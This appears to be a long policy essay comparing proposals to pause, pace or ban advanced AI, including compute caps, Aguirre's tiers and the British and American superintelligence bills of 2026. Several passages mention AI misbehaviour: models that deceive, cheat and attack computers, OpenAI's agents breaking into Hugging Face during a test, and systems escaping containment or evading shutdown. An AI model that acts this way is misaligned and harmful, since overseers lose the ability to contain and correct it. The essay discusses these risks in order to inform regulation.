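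His main argument is about how researchers would use the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on the models available was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but it is less persuasive against stopping now, because the MIRI draft would let researchers keep studying existing models.

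In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators in. After training a much more capable model, they would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Officials could halt the training or release of a model that did not meet the safety standard for its level of capability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That power is an if-then rule in which the government decides whether the condition has been met, so someone can easily support both approaches.

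Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's account that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic thus paused at its own discretion in the same year it weakened its promise to pause under stated conditions.

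Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the training begin, and that the company released two new models on 9 November anyway. The outside evaluators could in principle check such claims, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the promised full access, partly to protect intellectual property.

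Supporters of a ban have a more basic objection. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, because the companies would still be heading towards superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough if the driver cannot see the edge. After reading the second essay, he concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50 for the lower speed.

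Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to get from the start of recursive self-improvement to the level he fears. On that rough assumption, a 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 12 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The actual delay could be shorter because a company could use older models to keep improving its next one while it waited.

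Whether such a delay helps depends on how long safety research takes. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away and researchers need three years to make them safe. Halving the speed of development gives the researchers four years, which is enough, and in that case Miotti is wrong that slowing down achieves nothing. If they need ten years, the same slowdown fails. Pacing slows development without ensuring that the time gained is enough, whereas a phased plan sets a condition that must be met, however long that takes. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

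### Pausing late

If researchers learn more from more capable systems, the best time to stop may be just before the dangerous step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a mathematical version of this argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for the people who are alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and the average would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it now gives people longer lives on average when

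(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them would die in the meantime. In this model people have 40 years left on average, and about 2.5 per cent die each year. Suppose a year of research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent. A person who waits has a 97.5 per cent chance of living until the launch and an 85 per cent chance of surviving it. That is about 83 per cent overall, compared with 80 per cent for launching at once. If another year would cut the risk only from 15 to 14 per cent, the overall chance is about 84 per cent with waiting and 85 per cent with launching, so launching is better. Bostrom's full model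 also adjusts for quality of life, impatience and aversion to risk.

Bostrom expects the big reductions in risk to come late. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a company has an AGI that it has not yet released, researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes that safety research will then progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, at the earlier pace for several years, and very slowly after that. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best choice is to pause when AGI is ready, often for months or a few years. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some scenarios it is even best to speed up before AGI to reach this productive period sooner.

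An early pause could also make a later one harder. People who decide that the first pause was pointless may refuse a second. Better chips and methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends.

Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. It counts only existing people, so it ignores the future generations that extinction would prevent. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

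Another model gives the late pause less support. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, and calculates when a 12-month pause for safety research would reduce that risk most. The best timing depends on how much more productive research becomes as AI advances, and how much of what researchers learn early remains useful at the end.

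| Productivity of late research compared with early | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once (percentage points) | Fall in risk at the best start (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times | 100% | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| The same | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

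Waiting helps noticeably only if late research is more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. Even then, the gain is only about three percentage points, a small benefit for the risk of stopping too late.

This risk is the main objection to the late pause, because people may not recognise the right moment to pause. Bostrom assumes in his model that people know when AGI is ready and that it does no harm until they launch it, though he notes that in reality there may be no single moment of launch. He includes safety tests in one version, but these tests usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The Hugging Face intrusion is also a problem for his argument, since OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. If a system can break out while researchers are studying it, the period in which Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress is itself dangerous.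 Plan A is more cautious because it stops at the level of top experts, where containment should still work.

### Staying ahead of a rival

If a country stops to wait for safety research, a less careful one may build superintelligence first. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, since he does not want authoritarian states to build it before democracies do. He also thinks a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, because they compete for the same employees. He thinks any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he combines pacing with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

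Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves little time for one side to halt alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models such a race and finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. But this result follows almost directly from the paper's assumption that the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so it is weak evidence of how long the real lead would last.

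The American government went further than Amodei in autumn 2026. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press reported that at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His government still accepted some monitoring. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Vice President Vance sounded less confident than Trump, and Miotti recounts that he told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

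The policy of staying ahead also makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Chip controls might make a slowdown acceptable in Washington, but they also give Beijing a reason to be suspicious of it.

The case for staying ahead assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. If nobody can, a country gains nothing by being first, and Miotti argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country. The case for staying ahead is also much stronger against one country stopping alone than against a prohibition that binds both powers. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. He presumes Amodei would still refuse, because of AI's benefits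 and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. If that is right, competition with China is not Amodei's decisive reason for rejecting a pause.

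## Why limit general intelligence first

A government could forbid only particular AI abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Miotti and Aguirre would also limit how much a single system can do across different fields, because they think many of the other dangers follow from that breadth.

### From breadth to danger

Testers can check a narrow system because they know what it is for. Miotti points out, for instance, that the developer of a model that only looks for cancer in medical images can be confident that it will not hack anything.

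Aguirre separates three things about an AI system that may be hard to predict: the fields it can work in, the kinds of thing it does, and its results. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it does nothing except play chess, so only its results are unpredictable. With a general system, all three are unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text accurately, and the model acquired many abilities that its developers had neither intended nor predicted. This happened because the training text came from people doing many different tasks, and a model has to learn something about how to do those tasks to predict the text well. Testing such a model fully would require a list of everything it might be able to do.

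Breadth also makes human oversight easier to give up. When a narrow system does one step of a job, people do the steps around it and can notice mistakes. A system that can do every step can also do the checking, and a company that wants to save money will be tempted to let it. Aguirre thinks people have been hard to replace because they combine independence, breadth and competence. A machine with the same combination could take over whole jobs, including supervising other machines.

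A broad system could also help build its successor, since AI research requires programming, mathematics, planning and judgement about which results to believe. Aguirre describes several feedback loops in AI development. Improving hardware takes years, and developing a new model takes one or two. AI systems can generate better training data within months, and write better tools for themselves within days or weeks. In the last loop, AGI improves itself without people, at a speed nobody can predict. A narrow system can speed up some of these loops, but on this view only a general one could run the last.

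If all this is right, a limit on generality has an advantage over a list of forbidden abilities, because the list can cover only dangers somebody has already thought of. Removing one ability from a general model is also hard. The model has no separate part for chemistry that engineers could take out, and it may be able to use its training in other subjects to reconstruct much of what they removed.

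This argument is plausible but not established. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge set up a project on the subject, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, and described "the big question" as whether more general systems really bring more risk than specialised ones. The argument also depends heavily on current training methods. If engineers learned to set firm bounds on general models, as Miotti thinks possible, generality would matter less. *Bounded AI might be viable* explores the related idea of keeping a system's abilities and effects small enough that people can still interrupt it before an accident spreads.

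### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre does not consider breadth especially dangerous by itself. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter with the second. The appendixes to the essay give a rough test for each property:

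| Property | A system is strong in it if | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It can do long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people can easily make it do so | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | It has a wide scope, does tasks it was not trained for and can learn new ones | GPT-4 | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
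| Intelligence | It matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

The number of strong properties then determines what a developer has to do. The Future of Life Institute has recommended similar tiers, which it compares to the five classes of controlled drugs in American law.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
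|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a low risk of major harm, with further requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
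| 4 | Above the compute caps | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, performs at expert level but does only one kind of task and does not act on its own. It is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in tier 1, so Google DeepMind could train it freely and might need a safety case to release it.

A chat assistant based on GPT-4 is also in tier 1, because it is general but neither autonomous nor expert. If the company replaces GPT-4 with o3, the assistant becomes strong in intelligence as well and moves to tier 2. The company would then have to register the model before training it and let outside auditors test it before release.

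Suppose a company wants to build a research agent that reads the literature, chooses a question, writes the code and runs experiments for several days, all at the level of a good scientist. This agent is strong in all three properties, so the company would need approval before it starts training. A similar agent well below expert level would be in tier 2. An agent that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train would be illegal.

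The assistant and the research agent may be the same model. A developer can often turn a chat model into an agent by giving it tools and a program that feeds its output back to it. Aguirre's test for autonomy also covers systems that people can easily make autonomous, so on a strict reading many expert-level chat assistants already belong in tier 3. The strict reading seems safer, but it leaves few general, expert systems passive enough for tier 2.

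Tier 3 also permits a company to build AGI if it can guarantee that the risk is low, though Aguirre expects that for now no company could. To discourage companies from trying before the rules are in force, he would make them strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Everyone involved in creating the system would share the liability. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence and, in the worst cases, face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe, or trained with at most a tenth of the compute the cap allows.

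Aguirre puts liability first because it can be put in place quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, whereas a legislature could clarify who pays for damage without writing detailed technical standards. But he accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing a very large disaster. A company that expects to win an enormous market may take the risk anyway, and after a big enough disaster nobody could pay for the damage. So he would also let judges order a halt to dangerous work.

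### The compute caps

The tiers are backed by two hard limits, which governments could adjust. No one could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total to train a model and produce its output, or run a system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report any total above 10^25 FLOP and any speed above 10^18 FLOP per second.

The speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at their full rated speed. Running at that limit, they would take about four months to reach the training limit:

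10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the MIRI draft's. In March 2025 no company had trained a model above it, so the plan would have left every existing model legal.

How restrictive the speed limit is depends on the kind of model. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so under the limit it could do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 people. But o3 computed for so long on each puzzle in one reasoning test that it would have needed about 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the entire limit, to keep up with a single person.

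Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than most people do. The method in the appendixes counts every computation that could have affected a model's output, including those used to prepare the data. If a small model learns from the answers of a large one, the total includes the compute used to train the large one. This would close the gap that distillation leaves in many compute caps, if developers kept honest records of where their data came from. Compute used to train discarded models would not count.

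The appendixes give an example of how governments could introduce the caps in four steps:

1. The US government asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. Within about a year, companies have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers add controls to their hardware, so that large clusters need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.
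3. The United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA. Member countries restrict chip exports to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency, and the members give its limits the force of law. The agency can lower the limits if methods improve, or raise them if developers can offer something close to a proof of safety.

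Many phones already have the security features that these chip controls would use. A chip can sign messages with a secret key that nobody can extract. Officials could estimate where the chip is by timing its reply, since no signal travels faster than light. They could also permit only a small amount of computing at a time, then stop a model by refusing to renew the permission.

Aguirre concedes that the caps are blunt and, unless they are quite low, would probably not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do great damage. They are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence, while the tiers and liability are meant to deal with AGI. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which relies more on outright prohibitions, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

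### Ways to measure generality

Officials cannot enforce a limit on generality unless they can tell how general a system is. Nobody has a direct measure of generality, so officials would have to measure something that tends to rise with it.

Training compute is useful for regulation because officials can estimate it before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models need closer attention, because it rises with capability and risk and outsiders can verify it. But the paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter. If a filter wrongly selects a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, but a cap would prohibit the model.

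Compute is also a worse measure of a model's breadth than of its capability. A company could use as much compute to train a model that only generates video as one that writes software and gives legal advice. *Beyond Compute* lists several ways to make AI more capable that compute-based rules tend to miss, such as adding reasoning software around a model, combining many agents and spreading training over several sites. Aguirre answers that the caps are only a backstop and that people should judge individual systems by what they can do. This is a fair defence of the caps, but it means that the limit on generality depends on the other measures.

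Counting the tasks a system can do is the measure of generality closest to its definition. MMLU, for example, is a widely used exam in 57 academic subjects. By early 2025 the best models scored about 90 per cent on it, roughly the level of an expert in each subject, which no person could reach in all 57. But the same models still could not reliably carry out long, complex plans, which most professionals do routinely.

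An average score can also hide differences in breadth. If one system scores 60 per cent in each of ten fields, and another scores 100 per cent in six fields and zero in the other four, both average 60 per cent. The first is more general, but the second may well be more dangerous if AI research is one of its six fields. A test of breadth also covers only the tasks its designers thought of, so it may miss the unexpected abilities that the limit is meant to guard against.

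Another approach is to measure how long a task a system can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives models tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Long tasks usually require planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. If a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, then the model succeeds half the time when

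p^n = 0.5

For 20 steps, p has to be about 97 per cent, a figure Aguirre also gives, and for 200 steps about 99.7 per cent. Raising p by about three percentage points therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even if it has not learned to do anything new. The measure reflects autonomy more than breadth, especially since most of METR's tasks involve software.

Regulators could instead ask whether an AI can replace a worker, as *A Narrow Path* proposes to do with remote workers. A real job involves many kinds of task, including some that exam writers wouldn't think to include. But workers vary widely in ability, so someone has to decide which workers to compare the AI with. The comparison also has to wait until the system exists. Employment and revenue figures would come even later, because they depend on how quickly companies reorganise their work. Aguirre mentions leaked documents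 in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion, a test that a very profitable narrow product could pass.

A sensible regulator would probably use compute to select models for testing and then apply several of the other measures. This would work reasonably well for a tier system like Aguirre's. It is less suited to a prohibition, because a developer could be sure a model was illegal only after training it.

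### Whether useful AI has to be general

The obvious objection to limiting generality is that people want general systems. An assistant that can read a contract, correct a spreadsheet and draft a letter is more useful than three separate programs, and it can help with requests that no programmer anticipated.

In *Engineering the future*, another chapter of the essay, Aguirre replies that people "may lose surprisingly little" without AGI. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are fairly narrow. He thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any task they can define a score for. He adds that existing physicists and doctors could achieve a great deal with better tools. For broader work, engineers could combine narrow AI, ordinary software and general models of limited ability into a larger system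 that people can monitor. Each part would be well short of AGI, and people would make the important decisions.

Aguirre admits that delayed cures for diseases would be a real drawback. He still favors waiting, because people could build AGI later but may not get a second chance if they rush. This argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but less so for someone who is seriously ill now, as Bostrom's calculations illustrate.

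The reply is strongest for well-defined scientific problems and weaker for office work, where much of the difficulty is working out what the problem is. But the loss is smaller than the objection suggests, because Aguirre's plan would leave people with general assistants at or somewhat above the level of early 2025, and companies had barely begun to find uses for those. Miotti even expects society to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates without superintelligence. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on general ability, unless narrow systems can do most of that labour.

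### General ability from narrow parts

If engineers can combine narrow systems into something broadly useful, they might also combine them into something as powerful as AGI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how this could happen. He argued that people should think of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, not as a single artificial mind, and called the end point "comprehensive AI services".

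Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another and would have no reason to make plans for the world. If a customer asked for something that no existing service could do, other services would interpret the request, ask questions, suggest a design, and build and test a new system. Together the services could learn to do any task, which Drexler considers equivalent to general intelligence, although no single service would be a general agent.

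This supports Aguirre's claim that people do not need AGI agents to get most of the benefits. But it also weakens the case for limiting generality, because an inspector who examined Drexler's services one at a time might approve each one and miss the general ability of the whole. Aguirre's speed limit partly addresses this problem because it covers all the connected networks in a system, but it would not catch a collection of efficient services that stayed below the limit.

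Drexler's account of AI research is a bigger problem for the argument. He argues that as AI improves, it can automate more human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI will therefore speed up AI research step by step, and specialised tools can do this without any general agent. If he is right, limiting the generality of single systems would not prevent recursive self-improvement, and governments would need a separate rule against it, as in *A Narrow Path*. Drexler himself is less worried about fast research. He thinks it could safely produce better components as long as people carefully managed the products made from them.

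Since 2019, developers have mostly done the opposite, building large general models and turning them into agents, because one model that can do many things is convenient to build and sell. Drexler's design is therefore better evidence of what companies could do under a limit than of what they will do without one. He also warns that the services he describes could empower malicious people and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

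### Dangerous narrow systems

A narrow system can also do great harm. A model trained only on virology could help someone design a pathogen, and a program that only finds flaws in software could help someone attack a hospital. Neither needs to be general or autonomous, because a person can supply the intention and do the rest of the work.

Aguirre agrees that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. He expects powerful tools to give many more people the kind of help that today requires hiring a team of chemists, and he would restrict which models companies may publish. His answer to whether people can manage the risks of such tools is "a clear...maybe". He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can kill, but people know how it is dangerous and it does not act on its own.

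The comparison gives a good reason to limit generality even though narrow systems can also be dangerous. A government can name engineered pathogens in advance and write a rule about them, but it cannot do this for an ability that nobody has imagined. Limiting generality is still not enough, because a specialised biology model may need far less compute than a leading chat model and so could stay well below every cap.

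Someone who expects an engineered pandemic before an uncontrollable AGI has good reason to deal with biology first. A plan can include both limits on all general systems and rules for a single field such as biology, but the single-field rules should be easier to pass. The case for limiting general intelligence first therefore depends on AGI being both close and much more dangerous than misuse.

### Whether the limit comes too late

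When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, the best general models already matched human experts on some tests. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 56 per cent and its later model o3 reached 88, while human experts averaged 70. These questions all have known answers, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good problem or finish a months-long project.

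Aguirre also listed abilities in which general models still fell short of people. For each one he estimated, in per cent, how likely it was that AI would reach human level by a given route:

| Missing ability | Scaling up current techniques | Adding other known techniques | Developing new techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15 | 75 | 10 |
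| Predicting how the world will behave | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Originality | 50 | 40 | 10 |

One physicist concluded that AI was on course to surpass people broadly with techniques that already existed. His figures, from early 2025, are judgements rather than measurements. But if he was right, governments cannot count on a scientific obstacle to give them more time.

The best current agents are probably in tier 3 by Aguirre's tests. They do a wide range of tasks, match experts at many of them and can work for hours without supervision, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. His definition of full AGI is stricter, and high exam scores do not show that any model meets it.

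Exam scores are also a poor measure of how well a model can do AI research. AI companies have handed far more of that work to their models since Aguirre wrote, but a company can do this and still need people to choose the questions and judge the results.

A limit can therefore no longer prevent broadly capable agents from existing, but it can probably still keep them below the best human experts across the board. Aguirre wanted governments to act before developers reached dangerous levels, because people who have paid for a powerful system will press to use it, and others may steal or leak it. Governments could freeze general ability at its current level, which would be easier than forcing companies to withdraw their products. But companies would still have agents that already help with AI research, so the freeze would have to restrict that use from the first day.

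## Whether one country can begin alone

A single parliament could order such a freeze long before any treaty took effect. *A Narrow Path* therefore starts with national laws and builds its international bodies on them. The MIRI team thinks a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months. In *Plan A*, the American government stops new training runs only as part of its deal with China.

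Neither side thinks national laws are enough. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Miotti conceded in September 2026 that a national law does nothing about superintelligence built elsewhere, which only agreements between countries can address. The two sides disagree about whether a ban in one country makes those agreements easier or harder to reach.

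### What a lone halt gains

Amodei estimates that the United States leads China by about six months. Suppose the leading country is T years from superintelligence and its nearest rival is L years behind, moving at the same speed. If only the leader stops, the rival gets there after T + L years. The halt therefore delays superintelligence by at most L years, however long it lasts.

This assumes that the rival's speed stays the same. If the halt multiplies that speed by s, the time gained is

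(T + L) ÷ s − T

If T is three years and L is half a year, the halt gains six months when the rival continues at the same pace. It gains about 20 months if the rival slows by a quarter, and four years if the rival slows to half speed. But if the rival speeds up by a fifth, the halt loses a month.

A rival would probably slow down if it had been buying the leader's chips or copying its methods, but it might speed up if it hired the leader's idle researchers. Six months is therefore a sensible estimate for a halt that doesn't affect anyone else, but the effect on others may matter more than the lead itself. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that the rival decides to stop too, as supporters of national laws hope.

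Britain has a weaker case for acting alone, because American companies would continue at full speed under a British ban. Such a ban would be worth passing only for its influence on other countries.

### The British and American bills

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would write a first phase into law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI drafted that bill and advised on the American one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 and 24 September.

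| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage British security by overcoming the state's authorities | AI that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Permanent bans | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Superintelligence and systems with certain dangerous abilities |
| Temporary part | Suspension notices and emergency orders to individual companies | A freeze on AI trained with 10^25 operations or more |
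| What ends the temporary part | The end of the period set in the notice or order; for emergency orders this is at most six months, but renewable | A fully staffed new department that has made its safety rules |
| Maximum penalties | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; for companies, loss of the right to operate |
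| Status in December 2026 | No government support; second reading had been due on 13 November | Not passed; Sanders plans to revive it in January |

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft of the British text, defines a superintelligence as an AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel's bill uses almost the same words, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

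Testing whether an AI meets this definition would be as dangerous as testing for MIRI's, so the draft also restricts precursors. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers of computing power, which would have to record who uses it, how much and for what, but the draft doesn't cap its use. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid improving four skills in their AIs: hacking, manipulating people into doing harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. The draft counts a skill only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Anyone who deliberately improves such a skill would commit the same offence as someone who sets out to build superintelligence.

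The draft also addresses how much an AI may help to build another. Research counts as automated if an AI materially influences its aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. This test is easier to apply than the word "considerably" in *A Narrow Path*. But a company could perhaps comply by having an employee approve every stage without reviewing it. Such nominal involvement does not count under the draft's definitions of the four skills, but the draft has no similar rule for research.

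The British bans would take effect three months after the bill became law. The government would write the detailed precautions by regulation, and it would have to seek a worldwide ban and host or co-host at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months. Prohibition, monitoring and diplomacy would start at nearly the same time. The bans have no exit condition, and the temporary measures are orders to individual companies. The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop work that seemed to break the law and might contribute to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency order to a company that had broken no law, if its AI was approaching a dangerous level of skill, but would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it.

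The American bill has a clearer sequence, beginning with the permanent ban and the freeze. During the freeze, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an AI above the threshold, or deploy one that was not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The threshold is ten times MIRI's limit. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, companies could resume work, but would need federal approval to release advanced models. The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements.

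The condition for ending the freeze is about the regulator, not the safety of the technology. A president who disliked the freeze could fill the department quickly and issue weak rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty for years.

The permanent ban also covers precursors, which HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists as evading shutdown, making unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and recursive self-improvement. Employees who break the law but do not make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The prison terms are for company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own, if they were reckless, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

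### One system under both definitions

Suppose a company builds a swarm of agents that can only break into and disrupt computer networks. The swarm could cut the communications of the British police and army for weeks, but it could not run a business or design a drug.

Under the British definition, this swarm is a superintelligence because it can make the police and the armed forces ineffective, and the people who built it could go to prison for life. It probably isn't one under the American definition, because it is worse than people at most tasks and silencing one country's police for a few weeks does not disempower humanity. A prosecutor might argue otherwise if the swarm could do the same in Washington, since *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, counts undermining the US government as disempowerment. Otherwise the American ban would cover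 the swarm only as a precursor, because it can carry out cyberattacks.

The American bill would ban an AI scientific adviser as a superintelligence if it outperformed people at most cognitive tasks, however harmless it was. The British definition would not cover the same adviser if it had no means of threatening the state.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as these differences in approach. The summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That definition would have extended the ban to AGI and arguably to the best chatbots of the time. When they introduced the bill, an AI had to exceed people across most tasks to count as superintelligence, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Casar could then say with more confidence that nobody was going to take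 away people's ChatGPT.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill was close to becoming law. More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was still considering narrower measures against threats to national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and Sobel's was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

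The American bill went to committee in a Republican-majority Congress and was unlikely to pass, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, urged them to make a pause on advanced AI their first priority. Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Its chances are better than they were in September, but President Trump could veto it, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

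### The Direct Institutional Plan

The Direct Institutional Plan is ControlAI's strategy for getting laws against superintelligence passed. Campaigners explain the danger openly to the public and legislators, and propose bans through ordinary democratic channels. Under the plan, countries first pass their own laws, and an international agreement then enforces the ban.

ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* contrasts a public campaign with two other strategies. One is to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, as METR does. ControlAI objects that nothing obliges a company to stop after a bad result, so the testers leave the hardest part to someone else. The other is to place trusted people in AI companies and governments. There are only a few such posts, so people who share the same goal compete for them, and the public has no say. A public campaign can use as many volunteers as it can find, in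 any number of countries, and each success gives the next parliament an example.

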